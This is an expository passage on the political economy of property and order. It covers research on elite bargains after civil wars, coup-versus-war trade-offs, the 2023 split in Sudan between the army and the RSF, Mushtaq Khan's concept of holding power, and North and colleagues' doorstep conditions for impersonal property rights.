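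### Whether the argument excuses corruption

Any official who profits from a monopoly could use this theory to defend it by warning that reform would lead to war. The theory also makes such warnings hard to check. If violence follows a reform, the theory's supporters can say that the lost rents had been keeping the peace. If little changes, they can say that elites captured the reform, and if the reform succeeds, that the country was ready for it. Without a way to tell these cases apart beforehand, the theory can explain almost any outcome.

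When asked on the Governance Podcast for examples of countries where removing market distortions had increased violence, Weingast answered, "I'm not sure I can give a great example of that," and turned to Kenya's election.

Rents can also encourage violence. Rachel Kleinfeld studied several violent democracies for her book *A Savage Order*, which the Texas National Security Review discusses in *Book Review Roundtable A Savage Order*. She argues that some political and economic leaders deliberately let violent groups spread to protect their own privileges. In such places, leaving those privileges alone would help the violence continue. Gray also objects that North and his co-authors ignore what controlling violence may do to people's rights and freedom. A peace that depends on repression can seriously harm people outside the coalition.

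North and colleagues blame rents for holding back growth, but they argue that reform should suit the kind of order a country already has. Fragile states should first reduce violence and build specialised government agencies. Basic orders should make room for private organisations, and mature ones should strengthen the rule of law among elites. They accept that many of these steps would help elites first, and they state that their paper proposes no concrete policies.

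Weingast suggests encouraging trade and specialisation to make war more expensive. When the interviewer raised the economist William Easterly's doubt that outsiders know enough to carry out such plans, Weingast conceded that Easterly might be right.

This answer gives reformers a rough order of work but no way to identify which rents are dangerous to remove. They could at least ask who would lose income, which fighters those people could call on, and whether those fighters could win the income back by force. They could also expect an official who says that his monopoly prevents a war to name the people who would fight it.

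## Which elite bargains last after civil wars

A civil war destroys the old division of offices and rents, and the groups that still command fighters afterwards have to agree on a new one. These agreements often fail. *Synthesis Paper* (Cheng, Goodhand and Meehan 2018), a study for the UK government, cites an estimate that 60 percent of the armed conflicts that ended in the early 2000s resumed within five years. Research on why some bargains last has focused on who receives a share and whether each group's share matches its power.

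### Who gets a share

An *inclusive* elite bargain shares government offices, army posts and rents among leaders of all the major groups in a country. An *exclusive* one reserves them for leaders from a few groups. Lindemann (2008) used this distinction in *Do inclusive elite bargains matter?* to explain why civil war broke out in some African countries and not others.

He counted 24 countries in sub-Saharan Africa that had fought at least one civil war since 1945 and 22 that had fought none, leaving out two small countries. The table lists 55 wars, and 15 of the 24 countries had more than one. Poor countries have more civil wars on average, but Malawi, Tanzania and Zambia had stayed peaceful despite some of the worst economic records on the continent.

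Lindemann proposed judging whether a bargain is inclusive by checking which regions and ethnic groups the ministers, senior army officers and heads of state companies come from. He would also check which regions and groups receive import licences and land rights. Income from minerals and export crops is harder to trace because governments often hand it out secretly, so he suggested using public spending per person in each region as a rough substitute.

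Lindemann explains war by what leaders owe their followers. A leader with no access to jobs or contracts has nothing to pass on, and may lose his following unless he organises a protest or a rebellion. He expects war when exclusion lasts for years, covers most kinds of jobs and rents, and affects leaders with large followings. A government can suppress such leaders for a time, but Lindemann argues that a narrow coalition takes so much from the economy and invests so little that it eventually struggles to pay its soldiers.

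The 2008 paper set out this hypothesis without testing it. In his doctoral thesis, *Elite bargains and the politics of war and peace* (2010), Lindemann compared Uganda, where he counted 15 civil wars, with Zambia, which had none. The earlier table listed only five for Uganda, so the count depends heavily on what qualifies as a civil war.

Comparing one very violent country with one peaceful country can show how exclusion might lead to war, but not how often exclusive bargains survive. Hindsight can also mislead, because once a rebellion breaks out, it is easy to conclude that the bargain had excluded someone important. The list of peaceful countries included Burkina Faso and Cameroon, where armed conflicts have since killed thousands of people.

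Lindemann (2011), in *Inclusive Elite Bargains and the Dilemma of Unproductive Peace*, found that Zambia's broad coalitions helped it avoid civil war but often held back its economy. Governments created public jobs to keep every group represented, which bloated the public sector. Zambia avoided civil war altogether, though, which is different from keeping the peace after one.

### Why wars resume

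For *Why Peace Fails* (2012), the political scientist Charles Call analysed 97 civil wars fought between 1946 and 2007 and looked closely at fifteen cases in which fighting returned. As Cheng and colleagues summarise his results, political exclusion mattered more than economic or social conditions in whether war resumed. War was most likely to resume when a government went against what former rebels had expected from the peace. Call's concept of inclusion covers both formal power-sharing agreements and informal appointments that win over former enemies.

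Call chose the fifteen cases because war resumed in each of them, so on their own they can't show how often exclusion does no harm. The larger comparison partly makes up for this.

Cheng and colleagues drew on 21 case studies that the UK government's Stabilisation Unit commissioned from country experts. The experts worked from existing research and answered a common set of questions. The cases include the communist insurgency in Malaya in the 1950s, Colombia, Bosnia and Northern Ireland. The main conclusion is that large-scale violence subsides only when the distribution of offices and income matches the real distribution of power.

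Afghanistan is one of the study's examples. The Bonn Agreement of 2001 excluded the Taliban, who still had fighters and their own income from drugs and smuggling. The Taliban retook the country in 2021, three years after the study appeared.

The claim that bargains last when they match the balance of power differs from the argument for inclusion when a group becomes weaker. Tajikistan's civil war ended in 1997 with a deal that divided much of the economy, including the drug trade, among warlords. The government later concentrated power in fewer hands and used force against commanders who remained independent. The bargain became more exclusive, yet the country did not return to full civil war. If the excluded commanders could no longer threaten the government, the outcome fits the claim about matching power better than the claim about inclusion.

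Giving rebels a generous share may also fail to bring peace. The Lomé Accord of 1999 gave the rebels in Sierra Leone government posts and put their leader in charge of a commission on the country's minerals. Fighting resumed the following year.

The study is a weaker test than its 21 cases suggest. Cheng and colleagues started from the economist Mushtaq Khan's idea that deals last when they match the balance of power, and experts then interpreted each country with that framework in mind. Researchers can also easily judge a group's power by what happened later, which makes every failed deal look mismatched. A stricter test would estimate each group's fighters, money and foreign support before the deal and then see which deals failed.

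Where bargains held, the usual result was what the study calls *elite capture*, in which elites kept most of the benefits of peace. None of the 21 countries moved straight from war to a peace that broadly benefited its people. A lasting bargain between elites can also make other people's property less secure. In Guatemala, the postwar deals included large grants of land for mining, dams and export farming, which drove smallholders off their plots. Violent deaths there were also higher after the war than during it.

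Malaya is an exception because the government never reached a deal with the communist rebels. It did grant land rights to the Chinese population, from which the rebels drew much of their support. Many of these people then had more to gain from ordinary politics than from the insurgency. Giving land rights to people outside the elite helped end the war, although the rebels were also losing militarily.

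### Power sharing on paper and in practice

Statistical studies have mostly examined formal power sharing, because written agreements are easier to compare than informal deals. Caroline Hartzell and Matthew Hoddie (2003), in *Institutionalizing Peace*, studied 38 civil wars that ended through negotiation between 1945 and 1998. They distinguished four kinds of sharing:

- **Political:** guaranteed seats in the cabinet, parliament or civil service.
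- **Military:** places for former rebels in the army or its command.
- **Territorial:** self-government for a region.
- **Economic:** rules for dividing land, public money or income from natural resources.

Peace was more likely to last when an agreement included more kinds of power sharing. One explanation is that each kind protects against the failure of another. A former rebel who loses a cabinet post may still have allies in the army and a regional government to return to. However, enemies who already trust each other may find it easier to sign a detailed agreement, so the extra provisions might reflect that trust rather than cause the peace to last. With only 38 cases, it is hard to tell which explanation is right.

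In *From Words to Deeds* (2008), Anna Jarstad and Desirée Nilsson examined whether the parties to 83 peace agreements from 1989 to 2004 had carried out what they signed. Peace lasted longer where the parties carried out military or territorial provisions, but carrying out political provisions made no clear difference. They reason that merging armies or giving up territory is a large sacrifice, so a side that does it shows it intends to keep the peace. Giving up a cabinet seat is a much smaller sacrifice and easier to reverse. Here too the cause may partly run the other way, since former enemies can merge their armies only if the peace is already holding.

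Formal power sharing can also preserve the divisions that people fought over. Cheng and colleagues point to Bosnia, where the 1995 Dayton Agreement divided offices among ethnic parties and strengthened politicians who depended on ethnic loyalty. They think informal deals over income may keep elites together better than formal power sharing. But *From elite bargains to more inclusive politics* (2022) argues that formal commitments to equality give excluded people something to appeal to, as they did for the American civil rights movement.

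Sudan's peace agreement of 2005 contained all four kinds of sharing. It ended a long war between the government and southern rebels by dividing cabinet posts and southern oil income, giving the south its own government, and creating some joint military units. The south became independent in 2011 without the old war resuming. But each signatory had used the agreement to strengthen its control over its own half of the country and keep out rivals. South Sudan's ruling party split in 2013, and a new civil war began there. A study that measures only whether the signatories fought each other again would count this agreement as a success.

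### The choice between a coup and a civil war

Roessler (2011) argues in *The Enemy Within* that rulers exclude rivals, despite the danger, to reduce the risk of a coup, which is a seizure of power by people inside the government. A rival with a post in the capital and officers loyal to him can strike the ruler at short notice. If the ruler expels him, he has to raise a rebellion, often far from the capital. Expulsion therefore lowers the risk of a coup but raises the risk of civil war.

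The ruler and his rival face a commitment problem. Each places friends in the security forces to protect himself, and the other sees this as preparation for a coup. PRIO, a peace research institute in Oslo, says in its note on Roessler's 2016 book that existing members of the ruling coalition may also turn on the ruler if including the rival shrinks their shares.

A hypothetical ruler who cares only about staying in power shows how the choice works. Suppose that including the rival removes the risk of civil war and that excluding him removes the risk of a coup. The ruler will then exclude him whenever

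chance of a successful coup > chance of civil war × chance that the rebels win.

| Rival | Chance of a successful coup if included | Chance of war if excluded | Chance that rebels win | Chance of losing power if he excludes the rival | Ruler's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak and far from the capital | 15% | 30% | 20% | 6% | Exclude |
| Strong and close to the capital | 15% | 60% | 50% | 30% | Include |
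| Strong, and would command troops in the capital | 40% | 60% | 50% | 30% | Exclude |

In the last row, the ruler accepts a 60 percent chance of civil war because he is still safer than he would be with the rival in his government. He does not take into account the people who would lose their homes and businesses in that war.

A ruler has most reason to share power when his rival could take the capital from outside but would struggle to hold it after a coup. This is more likely when both have large followings that could fight their way back if forced out. Two strong opponents may therefore share power more reliably than a strong ruler and a weak rival.

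Roessler supports the argument with statistical evidence from Africa and a history of the war in Darfur, in western Sudan. President Omar al-Bashir broke with his powerful ally Hassan al-Turabi in 1999 and removed Turabi's supporters, many of them Darfuris. Removing them reduced the threat inside the government but cut its ties to Darfur, where some of them joined the rebellion that began in 2003.

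The trade-off makes the findings on exclusion harder to interpret. Rulers tend to exclude the rivals they most fear, so some countries with exclusive bargains were probably in greater danger to begin with. A ruler who included everyone might prevent a rebellion but lose office in a coup, and his successor could then exclude the former ruler's supporters.

### Sudan's split in 2023

Bashir's government armed local militias to fight the Darfur rebels. In 2013 it organised many of their fighters into the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), under Mohamed Hamdan Dagalo, a militia commander usually called Hemedti. Bashir also valued the RSF as protection against his own army. But in April 2019, after months of protests, the RSF joined the army in removing him.

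General Abdel Fattah al-Burhan, the head of the army, became Sudan's leader, and Dagalo became his deputy. They shared power with civilians until October 2021, when they removed the civilians in a coup. The country's two strongest armed groups now shared the government.

Sudan's army and the Rapid Support Forces (RSF) each had their own sources of income. The army controlled companies in arms manufacturing, construction, banking and agricultural exports. In 2020 the civilian prime minister, Abdalla Hamdok, complained that about 80 percent of public resources were outside the finance ministry's control. The RSF had taken over the Jebel Amer goldfield in Darfur in 2017 and earned money by supplying fighters for the Saudi-led war in Yemen. In *Exposing the RSF's Secret Financial Network*, the campaign group Global Witness (2019) used leaked documents to link the RSF to Al Junaid, a gold company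 owned by the family of its commander, Dagalo. Because so much of this income bypassed the state budget, neither commander depended on the other for his soldiers' pay.

In December 2022 Burhan and Dagalo signed a framework agreement that promised a return to civilian government and a single army. The army wanted to absorb the RSF within about two years, while the RSF asked for ten. In the meantime, Burhan's side wanted the RSF under the army chief, while Dagalo wanted it to answer to a civilian head of state. Fighting began in Khartoum on 15 April 2023, before they had settled either the timetable or the command.

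The dispute was a commitment problem because Dagalo would have had to give up his separate force before he knew whether Burhan would leave his gold business alone. Without that force, he could no longer threaten a war to defend his share. But a ten-year delay was dangerous for Burhan, because the RSF could use the time to recruit and buy weapons. The plan to put all armed force under one command therefore threatened the balance that had kept the two men together.

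Both men's ambitions to lead the country and their foreign supporters also contributed to the war. Still, Sudan is hard to reconcile with the idea that including the most powerful groups is enough to make a bargain last. The 2021 bargain included them and gave each a large share, but it had no way to change those shares, or the forces behind them, without leaving one side exposed.

*UN demands immediate end to drone attacks in Sudan* (Massoud, 2026) reports that the war had killed tens of thousands of people and displaced millions by October 2026. The RSF took much of Khartoum in 2023, and the army recaptured the city in 2025. Late that year the RSF captured El-Fasher, in Darfur, after an 18-month siege. *Humanitarian disaster looms in Sudan as Rapid Support Forces encircle El-Obeid* (Arab News, 2026) describes ethnic killings and mass executions in El-Fasher after its capture.

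Neither side was close to complete victory in November 2026. In the first half of the month, the army and allied former rebels from Darfur took more than 30 towns and villages in the Kordofan region, according to Al-Ghwell (2026), in *En Nahud and the beginning of the end of Sudan's war*. Meanwhile, the RSF was slowly gaining ground in the south-east, according to Hendawi (2026), in *Sudan war grinds on with RSF seeking to stretch SAF's resources thin*. Peace talks have repeatedly stalled over the army's demand for a broad RSF withdrawal, which would cover the cities, according to The Jerusalem Post's *RSF must withdraw from Sudan under US's peace plan, Sudan army says*. Withdrawal would again require the RSF to weaken itself before it could know how the army would treat it.

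The split between Burhan and Dagalo made elite property unsafe almost at once. While the two men governed together, Dagalo's RSF helped protect its own accounts and those of its companies. In May 2023, with the two at war, Burhan ordered Sudanese banks to freeze those accounts.

Ordinary owners in Khartoum had no forces of their own. RSF fighters occupied homes across the city, and looters emptied houses and shops. Xinhua's *Khartoum returnees struggle to rebuild livelihoods from ruins* (2026) describes a grocer, Mohamed Omer Tahir, who returned after nearly two years and found little more than the walls of his shop. He restocked it with borrowed money and help from relatives, but he now serves about ten customers a day instead of more than 200. A carpenter in the same report had lost most of his tools, which made it harder to earn the money to replace them.

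The army's return to Khartoum did not make property there secure. By July 2026, more than 2 million of the 5 million people who had fled their homes in the city had come back, according to Reuters' *Sudanese return home to a capital unready to welcome them* (2026). A month earlier, *Khartoum demolitions leave thousands homeless as 'state-sponsored eviction campaign' expands* (Amgad, 2026) reported that demolitions across Khartoum State had displaced hundreds of thousands of people. In November, *Sudan's capital gripped by crime wave blamed on SAF's militias* (Hendawi, 2026) described a wave of burglaries and thefts of cars and phones, with militias on the army's side as the suspects.

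## Holding power, a rival explanation of whose property is safe

Shopkeepers in Khartoum had no fighters to protect their stock and lost it, much as the theory of limited access orders would predict. But in many countries, people without fighters keep valuable property for decades, while some rich owners lose theirs to poorer rivals. The economist Mushtaq Khan explains such cases with a broader idea of power. In *Political Settlements and the Governance of Growth-Enhancing Institutions* (2010), he argues that a rule about property lasts when the benefits it distributes match the *holding power* of the groups it affects. Holding power is how long a group can hold out in a conflict by absorbing losses and inflicting them on others.

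### Where holding power comes from

Khan takes the idea from the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. Both would rather swerve than crash, so each holds out in the hope that the other will swerve first. Groups that quarrel over land, taxes or jobs are in a similar position, because a long conflict hurts all of them and the first to give up gets the smaller share.

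Money helps a group hold out because it pays for weapons and replaces lost income. Organisation lets leaders mobilise many people, and legitimacy keeps those people committed when losses are heavy. Groups also differ in how much loss they can bear. Poor people can sometimes bear more than rich ones, whose commitments and expectations may make a long conflict difficult.

A hypothetical strike shows why the richer side doesn't always win. A factory owner has reserves of 600 and loses 100 a month, so he can last six months. His workers have only 90, but they lose 10 a month, so they can last nine. If the owner hires replacements and halves his losses, he can last twelve months and the workers will give in first. If sympathetic townspeople then raise the workers' reserves to 150, the workers can last fifteen months and win without either side having used a weapon.

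Khan's concept is broader than the capacity for violence but includes it, because weapons are one way of imposing costs. The earlier calculation about two armed leaders also depended partly on their ability to bear losses. At even odds, a leader who would lose 5 by fighting needed a share of at least 30 to stay at peace, while one who would lose only 1 needed at least 34.

That calculation assumed that both leaders knew the odds. Khan argues that groups often fight because they don't, and fighting is often the only way to find out who can hold out longer. Each side can observe the other's wealth, but determination and skill at mobilising people are much harder to judge. If everyone could measure holding power, the weaker side would usually concede without a fight.

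### How power affects a property rule

Every property rule affects both how well people use an asset and who receives the income from it. Khan gives the example of a lake that people overuse because it is open to everyone. The government could give the lake to one owner or to a group, and either could limit its use. But each choice enriches different people. If the losers are well organised, they can break the rule, challenge it in court or fight, and enforcing it may cost more than the lake is worth.

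Even if the losers trusted a promise of compensation, their claims could add up to more than the gains from the rule. If protecting the lake is worth 100 a year and three groups each believe they deserve 40, no division will satisfy all of them.

Khan uses the term *political settlement* for a combination of power and institutions that can last. The institutions give powerful groups an income they accept, and that income helps them stay powerful. The economy must also produce enough, and conflict must stay at a level the society can tolerate.

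In the *capitalist* settlements of rich countries, owners of productive businesses earn enough from their legal property to outlast any rival group in normal times. Their taxes pay for the courts and police that protect them, and they can slow their investment if a government threatens them.

The political settlements of developing countries are *clientelist*. Their formal businesses are too small to dominate politics, and much of the holding power belongs to political organisers with large followings. Few of these organisers could run a factory profitably, so secure legal title to one would do little for them. They live off patronage, off-budget public money and payments for protection. A legal owner often has to strike a deal with them before his rights give him much protection.

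Khan argues in *Political Settlements and the Analysis of Institutions* (*African Affairs*, 2018) that organisations support, resist or distort a rule according to their interests and capabilities. A property law copied from a rich country can therefore produce very different results elsewhere, even if the local courts are competent.

### Four kinds of ruling coalition

Political organisers in clientelist settlements build their power in layers. A local leader gathers followers, a regional leader recruits several local leaders, and national leaders combine the regional groups. Followers supply votes or physical force in return for a share of the income, and they may switch sides if another patron offers more. Khan calls these groups *factions*. He classifies ruling coalitions by the strength of the groups outside them and of the lower-level factions inside them.

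| | Weak groups outside | Strong groups outside |
|---|---|---|
| **Weak factions inside** | *Potential developmental coalition*: long time horizon, strong enforcement (South Korea, 1960s) | *Vulnerable authoritarian coalition*: strong enforcement at first, but a risk of violent overthrow (Pakistan, 1960s) |
| **Strong factions inside** | *Dominant party*: long time horizon, weaker enforcement (India, 1950s and 1960s) | *Competitive clientelism*: short time horizon, weak enforcement (Bangladesh since the 1980s) |

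When groups outside the ruling coalition are strong, a ruler expects less time in power, so unlike Olson's stationary bandit, he has little reason to spare what he could tax later. Powerful members of his own coalition can also weaken enforcement. A president may sincerely promise to leave a factory alone, but the promise does little to protect the owner if the president depends on a local party boss who extorts money from the owner.

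A leader can rarely protect himself from both opponents outside his coalition and supporters inside it. If he brings in every powerful group, he has fewer dangerous opponents but more supporters who can block his decisions. Zambia's broad but economically weak coalitions are an example. If he leaves some groups out, dissatisfied supporters can join them. Each departure strengthens the opposition, which allows the remaining factions to demand more for staying.

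In 1975, Bangladesh's president, Sheikh Mujibur Rahman, tried to create a one-party state while facing strong groups inside and outside his party. Factions in the party conspired with factions in the army to assassinate him.

Competitive clientelism often follows when such attempts fail. It can be fairly stable if losing factions expect another turn in power. Khan thinks India achieves this partly because the national government can take over a state where an election has gone badly wrong and rerun it. Bangladesh has no such outside authority, and its governments have been more tempted to use the police and administration against opponents.

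### One industrial policy in two countries

Many governments have given new industries subsidies or protection from foreign competitors while the industries learned to compete. The policy usually works only if the government can withdraw this support from firms that fail to improve. The support is a conditional property right, because a firm may keep the income only while it performs.

South Korea enforced this condition from the 1960s to the 1980s. The ruling coalition faced little opposition from outside or from its own factions. Business owners were capable but politically weak. Japanese colonial rule had left few independent political factions for them to join, and after Japan's defeat in 1945 their links with Japanese industry damaged their legitimacy. A firm that lost its support therefore had no powerful allies to help it resist.

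Pakistan's military government also had an ambitious industrial policy in the 1960s. Khan describes South Asian business owners of that period as less technically capable than the Koreans but better connected. If a ruling coalition depends on many factions, even a small faction can protect a failing firm.

Suppose such a firm receives support worth 10 million a year. It would gain by paying a faction 3 million to defend that support, and the government will give up trying to withdraw it if losing the faction would cost the government more than 10 million. In a country where no faction has this much influence, paying one would not protect the firm's support.

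Pakistan's policy also met resistance from people who received little from it. Kelsall, Schulz and colleagues (2022), in *Political Settlements and Development*, summarise Khan's account, in which organised groups in the East opposed the government's concentration of rents in West Pakistan. A mass uprising overthrew the government in 1969, and civil war in 1971 led to Bangladesh's independence. *Industrial Policy under Clientelist Political Settlements in Pakistan* likewise attributes the country's disappointing industrial record to changes in its political settlement.

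The comparison cannot isolate the effect of holding power, because Korean firms also began with greater technical ability. Pakistan also had to govern two distant territories with very different interests.

South Korea is a difficult case for the idea that owners invest when they can retaliate against the government, because its firms invested heavily although they had little power to defend their privileges. In Khan's account, the rulers expected to stay in office and gained from industrial growth, so they had reason to keep supporting firms that performed well.

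Political weakness hurt owners more when their rulers had other priorities. Thai industrialists in the 2000s faced growing hidden taxes under Prime Minister Thaksin Shinawatra, who used populist redistribution to stay in power and favoured his own trading interests. In the Indian state of West Bengal, the ruling communist party depended on rural factions and neglected industry, and businesses expanded elsewhere in India.

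### Where the two theories disagree

Khan agrees with North and colleagues that elites in most countries receive privileges in line with their power, but disagrees about who has power. North and colleagues focus on people who command fighters or have ties to someone who does. Khan observes that the leaders of factions in developing countries often come from the middle of society, such as richer peasants and educated townspeople. People in this middle are wealthier and better educated than the poor, and far more numerous than big capitalists. Faction leaders from this background can threaten a government with demonstrations, strikes or lost elections.

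The two accounts differ partly in emphasis, since Wallis also recognises several kinds of social power, but the difference affects predictions about property. If a government disarmed every private group, a theory based only on weapons implies that those groups would lose their protection, while Khan would expect well-organised ones to keep much of theirs.

Violence also has a less central place in Khan's later work. Kelsall (2018), in *Towards a Universal Political Settlement Concept*, quotes Khan's 2010 description of a settlement as the way a society "solves the problem of violence". Kelsall defines a settlement as an agreement among powerful groups that ends a conflict. Khan (2018), in *Power, Pacts and Political Settlements*, replies that this definition assumes the groups will keep their agreement, when that is what needs explaining. He argues that a settlement emerges from the interactions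 of many organisations, perhaps thousands, and that nobody needs to have planned it.

Khan adds that the amount of violence is a poor guide to whether an order will last. Nigeria, South Africa, Pakistan and India have kept many of their institutions through long periods of serious violence. Tunisia seemed stable until 2010, when a street vendor set himself on fire after officials confiscated his goods, and the unrest that followed brought down the government. Khan therefore rejects the idea that challenging the distribution of rents necessarily brings violence. Zambia's peaceful loss of much of its copper income is consistent with his view.

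In both theories, rents can help keep the peace, but Khan gives them a larger role in economic growth. North and colleagues mostly treat closed markets as a drawback that societies accept in exchange for order. Khan thinks firms in poor countries often can't learn modern production methods without temporary support, even where their property is secure. Rents that provide this support help growth if the government can withdraw them, and can harm it if the firms are strong enough to keep them regardless. He allows for exceptions, since well-connected firms that sold to world markets helped drive growth in India and Thailand.

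The two theories also explain open access differently. Khan argues that North and colleagues are implicitly describing capitalist settlements in which many people own productive property. These owners want general rules because a government that can seize one owner's assets can threaten the rest. They may accept high taxes if the taxes apply to everyone in the same position.

Where only a few people own such property, the state may protect them without protecting anyone else. Khan suggests that this happened in late nineteenth-century Germany. He doesn't think every country will reach impersonal property rights. On his account, countries do so mainly by developing many productive firms, and legal reforms that come too early will fail.

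### A test across 42 countries

Kelsall and colleagues tried to make these ideas measurable. They asked 129 experts, about three per country, to describe politics since 1960 or independence in 42 countries, mostly in Africa, Asia and Latin America. The experts divided each country's history into political periods and answered detailed questions about the groups and leaders in each period.

The researchers used the answers to build two measures. *Power concentration* is the degree to which the top leadership can make and carry out decisions without other groups blocking them. The *social foundation* is, roughly, the part of the population whose groups are powerful enough to disrupt the settlement and have a place in it. Four countries illustrate the possible combinations:

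| | Broad social foundation | Narrow social foundation |
|---|---|---|
| **Concentrated power** | Rwanda | Cambodia |
| **Dispersed power** | Ghana | Guinea |

In a statistical analysis of all 42 countries, concentrated power was strongly associated with economic development, and a broad social foundation with social development. The first result supports Khan's claim that rulers achieve more growth when other groups cannot easily block or replace them. The second concerns whom rulers have reason to benefit, which his classification leaves out.

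The evidence from earlier case studies reviewed in the book is more mixed. Uganda's ruling party had more time than Ghana's competing parties to build expertise in bargaining with oil companies. Rwanda's strong government reduced deaths in childbirth fastest, but Bangladesh also made large gains despite its fragmented politics, partly through charities and private clinics.

The associations don't show that concentrated power causes growth, because growth also gives rulers money to strengthen their control. Hindsight may have biased the experts' answers here too, because the questionnaire covered economic and social policy as well as power, and an expert who knew that a government had industrialised its country might have judged it more powerful. The main outcomes are growth and welfare rather than property security, and a government strong enough to promote industry may also be strong enough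 to seize land.

### Inferring power from its results

Khan concedes that researchers can rarely measure an organisation's power before a conflict. He suggests judging excluded groups by their organisation and strategies, their success in past conflicts, and the benefits they have already won. The last criterion makes the argument circular, as in some of the research on postwar deals, because researchers would infer a landowner's holding power from whether he kept his estate, which is what holding power is supposed to explain.

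Researchers have not settled on a better method. Behuria, Buur and Gray (2017), in *Studying Political Settlements in Africa*, note that scholars have used the concept in different ways and studied it by different methods. Kelsall and colleagues also criticise Khan for advising governments while denying that his framework can predict which institutions will emerge. They argue that advice about a reform assumes past cases are some guide to what will happen next.

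Khan's answer is to look at how power has developed over time and how factions are organised, both of which researchers can observe without knowing who will win the next dispute. His account of South Korea largely avoids the circularity because he traces the weakness of business owners to Japanese rule and its end, well before the industrial policy began.

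## The conditions that let property rights become impersonal

Khan expects property rights to become impersonal where many owners of productive firms want general rules. Few such owners exist in most limited access orders, where elites depend on privileges that competition from newcomers would erode. Yet in the first countries to open access, the governing elites themselves passed the laws that opened it. A theory of the change has to explain why each step looked worthwhile to those elites.

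### What an explanation has to show

In their 2006 paper, North and colleagues set three requirements for any account of how a limited access order becomes an open one:

1. The account must start from institutions and behaviour that make sense in a limited access order.
2. Members of the dominant coalition must make each change deliberately and in their own interest, although the results may surprise them.
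3. The change must come through a series of steps that reinforce one another, and the existing political and economic systems must be able to sustain each step.

A law that lords pass to protect their own estates might meet these requirements if merchants later find it useful too. A king's grant of equal rights out of generosity would not meet them, and neither would a constitution that creates competitive parties and markets in a single year.

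North and colleagues identify three *doorstep conditions* that together make a move to open access possible: rule of law for elites, perpetually lived organisations, and political control of the military. All three can develop while most of the population still has few rights.

### Rule of law among elites

Wallis and North (2013) define impersonal rules as rules that "treat everyone the same" in both content and enforcement. Rule of law for elites is a weaker standard, under which an earl and a merchant may have very different rights as long as the courts treat all earls alike and all merchants of the same standing alike.

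Elites in every limited access order quarrel over land, tolls and inheritances. Because they deal with one another constantly, they develop customs for settling these disputes, and some elites act as mediators or arbitrators. In some countries, formal courts take over this work. Rule of law begins when anyone of the right standing can bring a case and receive an impartial decision that binds both sides.

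Suppose a court rules that a powerful earl must return a mill to a weaker earl. The powerful earl could keep it by force, but he expects to need the court in later disputes. According to North and colleagues, elite privileges usually belonged to an office or rank, such as archbishop or earl, and not to the individual. The other earls share that rank, so they have the same reason to support the ruling as medieval lords had to defend their manor courts.

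Powerful groups can still change a rule that threatens them. Wallis (2008) argues in *Institutions, Organizations, and Interests* that in limited access orders, strong organisations constrain the rules more than the rules constrain them. He contrasts the disputed American election of 2000, when Democrats put the rules above their party and accepted the Supreme Court's decision against their candidate, with Kenya's disputed election, after which rival parties ended the violence of early 2008 by changing the constitution to create the post of prime minister. A court can bind elites only if the losing side would rather accept defeat than damage the court.

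### Organisations that outlive their members

A *perpetually lived organisation* is one whose promises still bind it after its present members die or leave. A partnership does not qualify, because the partners must form a new one whenever one dies or withdraws. A corporation can qualify, because it continues when its members change and usually no single member can dissolve it. An organisation that the king can dissolve at will cannot be perpetually lived, however old it is.

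Roman emperors often left wills that named an heir and distributed their property, including control of some government functions. Their successors routinely ignored these wills and occasionally killed the named heir. The office of emperor lasted for centuries, but each emperor was above the law and could cancel his predecessor's agreements, so none could bind his successor.

Medieval European kings often did not honour their predecessors' debts, so people who lent to a king risked losing their money if he died before repaying them. Private organisations faced a similar problem. A charter may promise a company rights for a hundred years, but the promise is worth little if the next ruler need not enforce it. North and colleagues conclude that the state itself must become perpetually lived before it can support perpetually lived private organisations. They are less sure of the order of events,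 and suggest that the state and powerful private organisations may have to develop together.

A ruler might repay his debts just so he can borrow again. North and Weingast (1989), in *Constitutions and Commitment*, argue that this motive fails in major wars, when a ruler who may lose his throne cares less about the future. Suppose a king owes 100, and being able to borrow again is worth 15 a year to him, starting next year. With the discount factor of 0.9 used earlier, future loans are worth 15 × 0.9 / (1 − 0.9) = 135, so he repays. If war lowers the factor to 0.8, they are worth only 60, so he defaults.

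After the Glorious Revolution of 1688, in which Parliament replaced James II with William III and Mary II, the English state borrowed as the "king in Parliament", a body that survived the death of any monarch or member. Parliament passed a new tax with each long-term loan and reserved the proceeds for the interest. In 1694 a group of lenders formed the Bank of England, which managed the government's loans and could not lend to the Crown without Parliament's consent. If the Crown had stopped paying interest, the Bank would have had to stop its own payments, and the Crown would have lost its main source of new loans.

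Political control of the military means that one political authority commands all armed forces, under rules that the rest of the elite can enforce. It depends on the other two conditions. Elites who give up their own fighters need settled law to establish when the commander has broken the agreement. They also need lasting organisations that can punish him, for example by refusing him money.

### How wider access can pay

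When these conditions hold, members of the elite can trade safely with strangers, even across factions. They have less reason to fear that a war will divide them between rival courts, as in Wallis's example of the six business partners.

North and colleagues call trade between strangers impersonal exchange and consider its growth among elites the central feature of the transition. This trade also gives elites a reason to extend their rights to others. A merchant who can enforce contracts only against other members of the elite can safely lend only to them. If the courts also hear cases involving prosperous farmers, he can lend to the farmers too, and they gain a legal right. Shares in a company are easier to sell if the law protects whoever buys them. Opening an existing court to more people is much cheaper than creating one.

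These gains have to outweigh the rents that elites lose to new competitors. Suppose a ruling coalition has ten members, and admitting new traders would cost each member 2 but raise 30 in taxes. If the members share the taxes equally, each gains a net 1. If the king keeps all the money, the other nine lose and have reason to block the change. North and colleagues think revenue may be the most important force behind wider access. Massachusetts, for example, taxed banks to discourage new ones, then found that more banks brought in more money.

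Representation can widen in a similar way. Once a parliament exists, a new group can ask for seats in it instead of having to invent a way to bargain with the king. Mexico held uncompetitive elections for most of the twentieth century, so its reformers only needed to make them competitive.

Foreign rivals can also give elites a reason to limit their own privileges. A government that needs many soldiers may give them political rights in return, and the British navy improved its provisions by making suppliers compete for contracts. In each case, elites accept wider access because it helps them survive or grow richer. North and colleagues present these as possible mechanisms and leave tracing how they worked in particular countries to later research.

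### Did 1688 make English property secure?

North and Weingast argued that the revolution of 1688 made private property in general more secure, in addition to making the English state a reliable borrower. Their evidence begins with the Stuart kings, who ruled for most of the century before the revolution. In 1617 James I borrowed nearly £100,000 in London for one year. He paid the first year's interest but refused to return the principal, and the lenders waited until 1628 for repayment. In 1640 his son Charles I seized £130,000 of bullion that merchants had stored in the Tower of London, which caused many bankruptcies.

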